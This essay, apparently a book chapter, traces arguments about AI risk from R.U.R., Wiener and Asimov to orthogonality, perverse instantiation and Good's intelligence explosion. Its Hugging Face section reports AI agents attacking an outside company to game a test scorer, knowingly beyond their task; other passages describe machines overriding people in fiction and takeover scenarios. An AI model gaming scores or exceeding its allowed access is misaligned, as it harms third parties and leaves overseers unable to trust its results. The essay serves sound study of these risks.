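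Domin, who runs the robot factory in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, does not change his plans even when he hears of a revolt. When he thinks it has failed, he proposes building a factory in every country and making robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another instead of people. This is the most believable part of the play, and it does not depend on the robots' chemistry or their reasons for rebelling.

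### Pinker's objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fears of subjugation by machines confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human intelligence comes with goals such as dominating rivals and collecting resources because it is a product of natural selection, which is a competitive process. A clever machine built by an engineer does not automatically have those goals. In his introduction to the essay, the editor John Brockman quotes Pinker's remark that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

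Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point with an example from pulp magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive, and treated attractiveness as a property of the woman when it depends on who is looking. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, quotes the example and adds that an AI could be much less like us than an alien, which would at least have evolved and might care about food or injury. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, two of the people best known for warning about AI, agree on this question with one of the best-known sceptics.

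The objection rules out AM's innate loathing. It hardly weakens *R.U.R.*, in which intelligent robots want nothing until somebody changes them. Frankenstein's creature longs for company, but Victor modeled him on humans, so it is not surprising that he has human needs.

Pinker's account of the origins of human ambition is plausible, but it describes only one way a mind can become ambitious. If Hendrycks is right that companies and customers already select among AI systems, competition may shape machines too. Machines could also pick up ambition by imitation, as Radius does in the library.

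### The orthogonality thesis

Pinker separates goals from intelligence, and the technical case for worrying about AI has a similar premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, and uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

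A standard formula for rational choice shows why the thesis is plausible. An agent that maximises expected value picks the action

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent takes action a, and U(s) is how much the agent's goal favours that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and searches through more actions. Nothing in the formula limits what U can be. Suppose a chess program scores positions by how likely it is to win. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search will look just as skilfully for ways to lose.

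Bostrom's examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and one that makes as many paperclips as possible. He thinks either would be easier to build than an AI with human values, because human values are so complicated.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, not how common they would be or how easily engineers could give an AI the goal they want.

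In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He argues for this first in theory, using an idealised agent called AIXI that nobody could build, and then for physically possible agents.

The thesis establishes only a possibility, which is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be benevolent or that it must be a tyrant. The formula specifies the goal separately, but a language model has no separate place for a goal, because the same training shapes both its abilities and its inclinations. Some combinations of ability and goal may therefore be much more likely than others in practice, so a forecast about a real system also needs evidence about how its developers trained it.

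### Harm without hatred

An AI with no built-in wish to dominate people also lacks a built-in wish to spare them. Yudkowsky (2008) described the danger in a sentence that researchers still repeat: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The argument behind the sentence has several steps, none of which requires the AI to hate people. The AI has a goal that gives no weight to human welfare, and people, or the land and energy they live on, would be useful for that goal. Leaving people alone would therefore mean giving up whatever the AI could have made from those resources. If it also has the power to take them, it does. The claim that resources would be useful for almost any goal belongs to a second thesis, instrumental convergence, and the argument also needs an explanation of how the AI gets that power.

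Eden compares this with the way people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to. Builders destroy an anthill because it lies in the path of a motorway. These are good examples of harm without malice, but Eden also claims that the superior being may become more indifferent as the gap in intelligence widens. That doesn't follow. If intelligence and goals are independent, a wider gap gives the AI more power over people without making it care about them any less. People have set up reserves for animals far less intelligent than pigs.

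Whether a machine is hostile or indifferent matters most for what people can do about it. Frankenstein's creature might have become harmless if someone had been kind to him, and he asks for something Victor is able to give. AM's hatred gives it a reason to keep five people alive. Kindness would make no difference to a paperclip maximiser, and it would have no use for prisoners. People could bargain with it only while they had something it needed. Butler's machines, too, would be kind to people only for as long as they needed them.

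Pinker also considers the accidental version and calls it self-refuting. It requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argues that intelligence already includes the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions and balance conflicting goals.

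Pinker's point about the AI's mistakes conflicts with his own objection to the revolt story, which is that being smart is different from wanting something. If that is so, he cannot rely on a smart machine to want what its users want. It could understand their wishes without being motivated to fulfil them, just as a good confidence trickster understands his victim's wishes. How a machine might end up with the wrong goal is a separate problem, that of misspecified goals.

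His point about the engineers is stronger. Developers do test their products, and Pinker notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks. But by his account, this happened because governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve regulations and designs. That method works when an accident leaves people who can study it and do better next time. Tests of an AI capable of disempowering everyone would have to reveal the danger before the first such accident.

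### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips. This hope assumes that moral truths exist, that great intelligence would discover them, and that a mind that understood them would act on them.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the assumption about action. He held that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know all of ethics and go on making paperclips. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing we would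 recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but he points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty is needed to appreciate moral facts and still be highly effective at achieving its goals.

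This distinction is easy to miss. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the case for AI risk he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest of Yudkowsky's account of orthogonality full of jargon and wrongly assumed that its clauses all meant roughly the same thing. One of them was that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is, roughly, the view that a person cannot sincerely accept a moral truth without being moved by it. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if internalism were true.

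Bostrom's defence relies on a narrow definition of intelligence, which limits what it can show. A superintelligence would presumably be good at discovering truths in physics, history and mathematics. If moral truths exist and careful thought can reach them, it would be odd for such a mind to miss them. The thesis allows that it could, but does not show that this is likely. Someone who believes in moral discovery can therefore accept that a superintelligence need not be good and still maintain that it probably would be.

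The view that a machine could discover morality is philosophically respectable, but relying on it is a poor safety plan. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral truths exist, and developers cannot settle the question with a test. Moral truths might also not suit us, though people who count on a machine to discover them usually assume they will. If morality required as much happiness as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with beings that can be happier on fewer resources.

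### What is left of the revolt

Much of the popular image of the robot uprising is based on the idea that a machine will want to rule people simply because it is more intelligent than they are. Pinker's objection defeats that idea, and Bostrom's thesis rules it out just as firmly.

The objection does not rule out a hostile machine whose motive has some other source. Writing in 2016, Eden considered it safe to ignore the possibility that AI systems would develop human traits spontaneously, but that does not cover traits learned by imitation. Language models are pretrained on an enormous record of human behaviour, including revenge and the pursuit of power. Bostrom himself suggests that a machine made from a human template might inherit human motives, although he had in mind a detailed copy of a brain, which a language model is not. Whether a language model picks up such motives, or only the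 ability to write about them, has to be tested by experiment and cannot be inferred from the theory of natural selection.

The objection also does not address how the makers behave. Pinker advises anyone worried about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, "Don't build one." But the makers in *R.U.R.* set out to build a cheap worker, and at each stage somebody has a good reason to continue. They start work on pain nerves so that the robots will not damage themselves, and later fill orders from governments that use them as soldiers.

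Victor Frankenstein did take the advice, and orthogonality makes his reasoning look sounder than his nervousness might suggest. If a mind's intelligence reveals so little about its goals, he could not have predicted the second creature's behavior from her intelligence and would have had to bring her to life to find out.

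## Machines that do what they were told and not what was meant

Victor Frankenstein could not tell what his second creature would want. Someone who chooses a machine's goal at least knows what it is, but that may not make him safer. Many people in old stories about wishes knew exactly what they had asked for and still regretted it.

In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy whose master is out uses magic to make a broom fetch water. The broom obeys, but the boy has forgotten the word that stops it, and the house begins to flood. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water until the master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's short story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a soldier back from India gives an elderly couple a dried paw that grants wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. The next day a man from the factory where their son works tells them that machinery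 there has killed him. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son alive again, something knocks at the door in the night, and the father uses his last wish to send it away.

The broom just keeps doing its job. The paw seems intended to hurt people, since there are many ways to come by £200 and it finds one of the worst. Jacobs explains that a holy man put the spell on it to teach people not to meddle with fate. A machine has no such purpose, so the broom is the better model for it, except when the easiest way to reach a goal happens to be a terrible one, which is the case that most of the later technical argument is about.

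### Wiener's article of 1960

Both stories appear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which Norbert Wiener adapted from a lecture to American scientists in December 1959. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The article attacks the comforting belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, so that they can always step in and change its course.

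His evidence is a checkers program at IBM. The simplest kind of game program scores each possible move by adding up features of the position, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out which weights would best have separated the games it won from those it lost, then plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer, who knew the learning procedure but no longer had a working understanding of the program's strategy.

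Wiener grants that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but that understanding may come too late, as it does for a driver who sees the wall only after hitting it. He compares the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Even a working off switch therefore helps only if somebody knows in time that there is a reason to press it.

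He imagines a bottle factory with a program for maximum production. Its owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Bottle-making is slow enough that the owner could have intervened on any working day, but he is ruined because he learns of the damage too late.

Wiener's worst case is a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game leave out something the country cares about, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" in a war that destroys the country.

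Wiener concludes that if people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Serious harm requires both a bad purpose and no chance to correct it in time. The weak point is his advice to be sure, because the people in the wish stories were also sure, and Wiener offers no method beyond a strenuous use of the imagination.

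Some of Wiener's supporting material belongs to other arguments. He lists the genie of the *Arabian Nights* among literal-minded magical agents, but that genie is simply hostile and has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him. He also compares machines to slaves, whose masters want them to be both intelligent and subservient. Wiener thinks nobody can have both completely, since clever Greek slaves must often have managed their duller Roman owners. Bostrom takes the opposite view in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve people and which has no desire to revolt. Wiener's argument about the factory doesn't depend on the slave comparison, because the factory has no desire to revolt either.

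### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He says that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of the machine that was not put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also supplied. Samuel says that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

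Few people were better placed than Samuel to argue that nothing comes out of a computer that has not gone in. His argument answers anyone who suspects computers of secret desires, but Wiener had not suggested that they have any. The programmer of the bottle factory put in every instruction, and the bankruptcy follows from those instructions. Samuel's claim is true only in the sense that Euclid's theorems are already in his axioms, which a schoolboy can accept without knowing a single theorem. Samuel's own program surprised him and beat him, which it could hardly have done if he had known every move it would derive.

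The phrase about subsidiary intentions is close to a concession to Wiener. He was worried that a machine that works out its own intermediate steps may take some that the programmer never considered and would have forbidden. The choice between magic and an illusory will is also a false one, because a program can surprise its author through ordinary arithmetic, whatever one thinks about free will.

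Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an earlier, more optimistic paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981) admitted that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. He thought that Wiener in later life had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. That was a reasonable judgement in 1981, because computers had been very useful and had not caused ruin on the scale Wiener feared.

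In the same comments, Samuel endorses Wiener's earlier opinion that the danger in machines comes only from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Giving a powerful machine a foolish goal is one such shortcoming. Samuel and Wiener agreed about the source of the harm but disagreed about how much to expect. Samuel also disliked seeing people blame computers for human failings, and he was right, but assigning blame correctly does not prevent the harm.

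His slogan is even less reassuring about modern systems. Samuel chose the features his program could weigh, and learning only changed their importance, whereas nobody chooses the features inside a large language model. People still supply the text and the rewards, so in a sense nothing comes out that has not gone in, but the model's output is hard to predict from those inputs.

### The humanoids of *With Folded Hands*

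Thirteen years before Wiener's article, Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) described robots with a purpose that only resembled a good one. The small black robots, called humanoids, follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in an ordinary American town and offer their services on free trial. Underhill, who sells a cruder kind of robot, is soon out of business and has humanoids in his house.

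The humanoids are polite, tireless and better than people at everything. They install doors that only a humanoid can open. They take over the kitchen because knives and hot stoves are dangerous, and they stop sports and laboratory work for the same reason. When people become miserable, the humanoids treat this as another harm to guard against, with drugs or, if necessary, brain surgery.

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His scientific discoveries had led to a terrible war on his home planet, and he built the humanoids so that people could never fight another. Because he no longer trusted people, he also made the directive impossible to tamper with. When he tries to destroy the humanoids' central brain, they stop him and operate on him. He wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them.

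Sledge had thought of obedience, since the directive contains the word "obey", but he had not settled what should happen when a person orders a humanoid to leave him in danger. The humanoids always choose protection. The directive also doesn't mention freedom, or having something worthwhile to do. Sledge's second mistake was to prevent anybody from changing the goal. He was afraid that somebody would change it for the worse, but this also meant that nobody could correct his first mistake.

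At the end Underhill, afraid of the operation, assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy. The machines have made complaining dangerous, so they would hear no complaints even if they had been told to heed them. Like Wiener's ataxic patient, who gets no signals from his own body, the humanoids lack feedback, but they have cut it off themselves.

The story explains the humanoids' goal better than their power. They conquer many planets with no serious opposition, largely because Williamson gives them a physics that nobody else understands. The free trial is more convincing. People let the humanoids in because the service is excellent, and by the time they want to cancel it, they have no way to do so.

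### The Three Laws in "Runaround"

Isaac Asimov took the view that engineers would build safeguards into a robot as they do into any other tool. He first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the short story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
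3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

Asimov used his Three Laws of Robotics mostly to write stories about what could go wrong, though people sometimes cite them as a serious proposal for making AI safe.

In "Runaround" two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury, where the equipment that protects them from the sun needs selenium. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Hours later Speedy is still running in a circle around the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk. Donovan had given the order without any special urgency, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its sense of self-preservation because it was an expensive model. The danger near the pool increased as Speedy got closer, so it circled at the distance where its drive to obey the order balanced its drive to protect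 itself.

Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the selenium pool with constant strength a, and the danger pushes back with strength b/d at distance d from the pool. Speedy stops approaching where the two are equal, at d = b/a. Doubling the order's urgency halves that distance and doubling the robot's instinct for self-preservation doubles it, but in both cases Speedy stops short of the selenium.

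As written, the Laws should not produce this deadlock. An order outranks self-preservation, so Speedy should walk into the pool even if that means being destroyed. The deadlock arises because the engineers have turned a strict ranking into forces that can balance. The robot follows the mechanism they built rather than the rule they had in mind, a problem familiar to anyone who has tried to put a rule into a machine.

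Donovan also never told Speedy the most important fact, that he and Powell will die without the selenium. If Speedy had known, the First Law would have made it fetch the selenium at once. The engineers try to drive Speedy home by increasing the danger, but it only settles into a new circle. Powell then walks out into the deadly sunlight, where Speedy can see that he needs rescuing. The First Law overrides both other forces, and the robot recovers.

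The rescue works because this First Law is sound and Speedy recognises the harm. In other circumstances the same law could cause trouble, because it requires a robot to prevent harm as well as to avoid causing it. Taken far enough, the duty to prevent harm leads to Williamson's humanoids or, on a larger scale, the secret government of "The Evitable Conflict". Dropping that duty would be worse in another way, since a robot could then watch a child drown. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as harm, how likely it must be, and how much of it a person may choose to risk, which the Laws don't specify.

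### Perverse instantiation and the paperclip maximiser

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced a technical name for the wish story, "perverse instantiation." *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes it as an AI doing what someone asks, but in an unforeseen and destructive way.

Bostrom's example is an AI with the goal of making people smile. According to a discussion of it published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the AI might find jokes too laborious and instead paralyse everyone's face into a permanent smile. The programmers could forbid direct interference with facial muscles, but the AI could then stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each new clause blocks only one route, so the programmers have to think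 of every terrible route in advance, because the AI can use any they miss.

People are bad at making such lists because they rarely think of plans that would horrify them. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whichever future best fits a description. Its owner wants his elderly mother out of a burning building. A neighbour might help or might pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building. The Outcome Pump could bring about an explosion, because that would also get her out. The device has a Regret Button for cancelling a bad result, but a burning beam falls on the owner as he reaches for it.

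Banning all unforeseen methods would be a poor solution, since finding them is one of the main reasons to use a capable machine. Samuel would have had little use for a checkers program that played only moves he had already thought of. The machine has to distinguish welcome unforeseen methods from unwelcome ones, which requires a great deal of information about what people value.

The most famous example, the paperclip maximiser, is in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He uses it to illustrate both an arbitrary goal and a mistake, in which a well-meaning team of programmers gets the goal system badly wrong. The resulting machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

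This is Wiener's bottle factory with a more powerful machine. The bottle factory stops production when its owner runs out of money for glass. A superintelligence strong enough to take what it needs can continue without money. Its goal is no more foolish than the factory's, but bankruptcy no longer protects the people outside.

*Superintelligence 12* also notes that for such a disaster to happen, somebody would first have to succeed in building an AI of unprecedented competence. Pinker doubts that engineers this skilled would be so careless, but their carelessness may not show while the machine is still weak.

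The paperclips have probably made the argument easier to dismiss, because nobody wants a universe full of them. The same paper describes a more plausible danger in one sentence. A superintelligence might irreversibly create a world that people would now judge desirable but that turns out to lack something essential to a good life. Sledge's peaceful planets are much closer to that world than to a heap of paperclips.

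### Variables the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, put the point in terms of optimisation. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) observes that when a system can change n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. He connects this with the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat.

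An objective gives no weight to variables it leaves out. A route planner whose only objective is to save time will choose a route that is one second faster, however much extra fuel, noise or danger it involves.

Russell was right to say "often", since a variable that has no connection with the objective may not move at all. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, points out that the claim is not obvious. It is likely to hold if a system maximises or minimises something so hard that it reaches unusual values, but this is less clear if the system only has to reach an ordinary value. An order for ten thousand bottles is therefore safer than an order for as many bottles as possible. But as the title warns, asking for steadiness can be dangerous too, because a machine that must keep the number as close to ten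 thousand as it can can always find another source of error to remove.

An invented example shows how an omission can turn a useful machine into a harmful one. A town puts a safety machine in charge of daily life. The restriction r runs from 0, where the machine leaves people alone, to 1, where they live like Underhill. Injuries come to 100(1 − r) a year, and lost liberty costs 150r², in units that are each as bad as one injury. Squaring r makes light restrictions cheap and heavy ones very expensive. The full cost is

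C(r) = 100(1 − r) + 150r²

| Restriction r | Injuries | Lost liberty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 67 | 17 | 83 |
| 2/3 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The best choice is where a little more restriction would add as much cost as it saved. The slope of C is −100 + 300r, which is zero at r = 1/3, and the total cost there is about 83. A machine told only to reduce injuries doesn't count the second term, so it picks r = 1. It reports a year with no injuries, but the true cost is 150, compared with 100 if the town had no machine.

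Suppose next that the machine is too weak to push r above 1/3. It will raise r to 1/3 and stop there, which happens to be the best value. The town will conclude that the machine works well and ask for a stronger one. The stronger machine has the same goal but does worse, and once it pushes r past 2/3, it does more harm than good. Trials of the weak machine would not have revealed this problem.

The objective has to include liberty and also give it about the right weight. If the programmers count liberty at half its true value, the machine sets r = 2/3 and the town is no better off than it was without the machine. If they count it at a third of its true value, the machine sets r = 1, just as it would if they had left liberty out.

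If lost liberty counted for only 50r, complete restriction would be the best policy, and leaving liberty out would do no harm. An omission matters when the missing item is valuable and the machine can gain by sacrificing it. Real towns also have no agreed way to weigh injuries against freedom, so the difficulty begins before anyone writes code.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had not given them Hugging Face as a target. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

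According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that an oversight had made impossible to pass honestly, so they looked for another way to get a passing score.

This is uncomfortably like Wiener's war game. The score was meant to measure skill at a task, and the agents pursued it at the expense of the task and of an outside company. But Wiener's machine follows a rule for victory that somebody wrote down, whereas nobody told these agents to pass by any means available. One plausible explanation is that training that rewards passing scores had taught them to value the score itself. METR's finding about their apparent motive is consistent with that explanation but does not establish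 it.

The agents evidently knew what the designers intended and treated it as an obstacle. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. They also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way.

### Machines that understand what people mean

Warnings about machines that take requests too literally, like genies, can seem out of date. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, once imagined a household robot of the late 2020s whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the cat because it does not understand that a cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. It is now roughly the late 2020s, and any good chatbot understands this. Nor would it suggest paralysing people's faces if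 asked for ways to make them smile. People routinely type careless, misspelt requests into such systems and usually get what they meant.

This is a serious objection to the version of the argument in which disaster follows because a machine cannot grasp the unspoken parts of a request. Wiener expected bad results whenever people did not fully communicate their purpose. Language models have learned much of what people usually leave unsaid, so programmers seem to have less need to attempt the hopeless task of listing every exception.

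The usual reply, which also applies to Pinker's version of the objection, is that a machine can understand an aim without adopting it. Bostrom had already suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out what they really meant by a request, which would reduce the risk from bad wording. But he added that its designers would still have to choose its highest goal with great care.

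By itself, the reply shows that a machine can understand an aim without adopting it, but not that this will happen. Developers train models to act on what users want as well as to understand it, and in everyday use this works most of the time. A model that already has a good idea of what people mean should also be easier to train to act on it than a machine that has to learn human values from nothing, an advantage Wiener and Asimov could not count on.

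In the Hugging Face attack, the agents knew the limits of the task and crossed them. This is evidence that AI systems can still depart from what was meant in practice, even when they understand their instructions. But it was one incident, in a test of hacking skill where many of the tasks were impossible, so it would be rash to infer from it how an assistant handles an ordinary request such as booking a train.

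Better understanding of what he meant would not have helped King Midas, who meant exactly what he said but had not considered that his food would also turn to gold. Sledge, too, sincerely wanted machines that would protect people from themselves. For such cases, Bostrom suggests asking the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. A machine that acted on such an estimate might rightly have refused Midas his gold. It might also have told Underhill that he would be glad of the operation if he reflected on it, and he would have needed some way to say no.

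## Machines that design better machines

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had six months to notice his mistake, and Underhill at least saw the humanoids arrive. Other early writers feared that people would get much less warning, because machines would design better machines, which would design better ones still. I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The idea is mostly about how fast machines could gain power, and very little about what goals they would have.

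### Von Neumann and Turing

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design some of the first computers, considered whether a machine could build something more complicated than itself. In passages that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he suggested that an automaton (a machine that runs by itself) can only build less complicated automata unless it exceeds a minimum level of complication. Above that level, automata could reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois the next year, he said that above a critical size the process could become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

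Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb, and his threshold resembles the critical mass of plutonium, below which a chain reaction dies out and above which it grows. His claim is weaker than this comparison may suggest. Machines must pass his threshold for an explosion to occur, but passing it does not guarantee one, because he says that each automaton could produce something better than itself without saying how much better. If the first descendant is one unit better than its parent, the next is half a unit better, the next a quarter, and so on, then every generation improves on the last but the total gain never reaches two units.

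Neither passage is a warning. Von Neumann was writing about complexity rather than intelligence, and he didn't discuss what would happen to people.

Turing discussed machines overtaking humans in his 1951 talk on a "heretical theory" of intelligent machinery. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Turing's machines improve by learning, do not die, and can sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He does not mention machines designing their successors, which would be the most obvious reason to expect a sudden change.

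Turing also moves very quickly from intelligence to control. Intelligent people often live under less intelligent governments, so a machine that outstrips human thought would not automatically end up in charge. To explain how it would, Turing only refers his audience to Butler's *Erewhon*, where the danger is that people gradually come to depend on machines. He does not explain how this slow route to power fits with machines that outstrip people quickly, though it would be unfair to expect much more from a short talk.

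### Good's explosion

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In a 1959 report for IBM, he wrote that a good enough machine could be "put to work designing an even better machine", and that an explosion "will clearly occur" then. He thought this would lead to utopia or human extermination depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". This is an early statement of the alignment problem, but Good did not say how to solve it.

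Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might develop such a machine. The main task was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than the human baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop "explosively", meaning far faster than ever before. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

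The guess was badly wrong, but the essay is more careful than the famous passage he wrote three years later. Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people might have to settle for machines that are "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. He thought the odds were against any ceiling. If there was one, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses, who might also find a way to remove it. An associate editor of the book added a note that even an excellent artificial intelligence might make slow progress on some very hard scientific problems, such as psychical research.

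Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This weakens the objection, but a similar problem arises if the changes are large, because the machine may not care much for what it would become.

### The argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. Most of the paper is about something else, a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which Good thought engineers would need in order to build the machine. The explosion takes up only a few sentences. With the steps separated, they amount to this:

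1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. (This is a definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines.
4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine could do the same, and so could the one after it.
6. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

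The third step follows from the first two. The fourth does not follow from the third, because a machine could be better than people at design without being able to design a machine better than itself. Good needs to add that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A machine that is better at design than they are should then be able to design a better one.

With this addition the argument is fairly strong, but it assumes that the limit on progress is design skill. If people succeeded mainly because they had huge numbers of chips and a lot of text, a cleverer designer with the same chips and text might not get much further. Good also compares the machine with one person, "however clever", whereas thousands of people work on a modern AI system. A machine that surpassed each of them might still be less productive than all of them together. This second problem is easier to answer, because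 anyone with such a machine and enough computers can run many copies.

The fifth step could fail if machines reached the ceiling that Good discussed in 1962. The sixth depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Good does not discuss either, and says only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### "Docile enough"

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden quotes the sentence in full, but others often leave out the condition. For instance, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence with a full stop after "make".

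According to an excerpt in Gizmodo from a book about AI risk, people also tend to forget that Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." At the time, then, Good was more worried about not having the machine than about its dangers.

His condition is harder to meet than it sounds. People are supposed to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they need to know that its advice is honest before they have the means to control it. A machine that was not docile could give advice that sounded just as good. The arrangement could work if people had an independent way to check the advice. In some subjects, such as mathematics, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, but that is probably not true of advice about controlling a mind that nobody fully understands.

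The condition also covers only the first machine, but the argument depends on a series of machines, each of which has to pass its docility on to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that every redesign has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing it. The chance that the latest machine is still docile would be about 90 per cent after ten redesigns and 37 per cent after a hundred. A docile machine would presumably try to make its successors docile too, and might get better at this with practice, so the risk at each redesign could fall over time. But if the redesigns came quickly, people would have little time to find out whether it was falling.

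### Vinge's singularity

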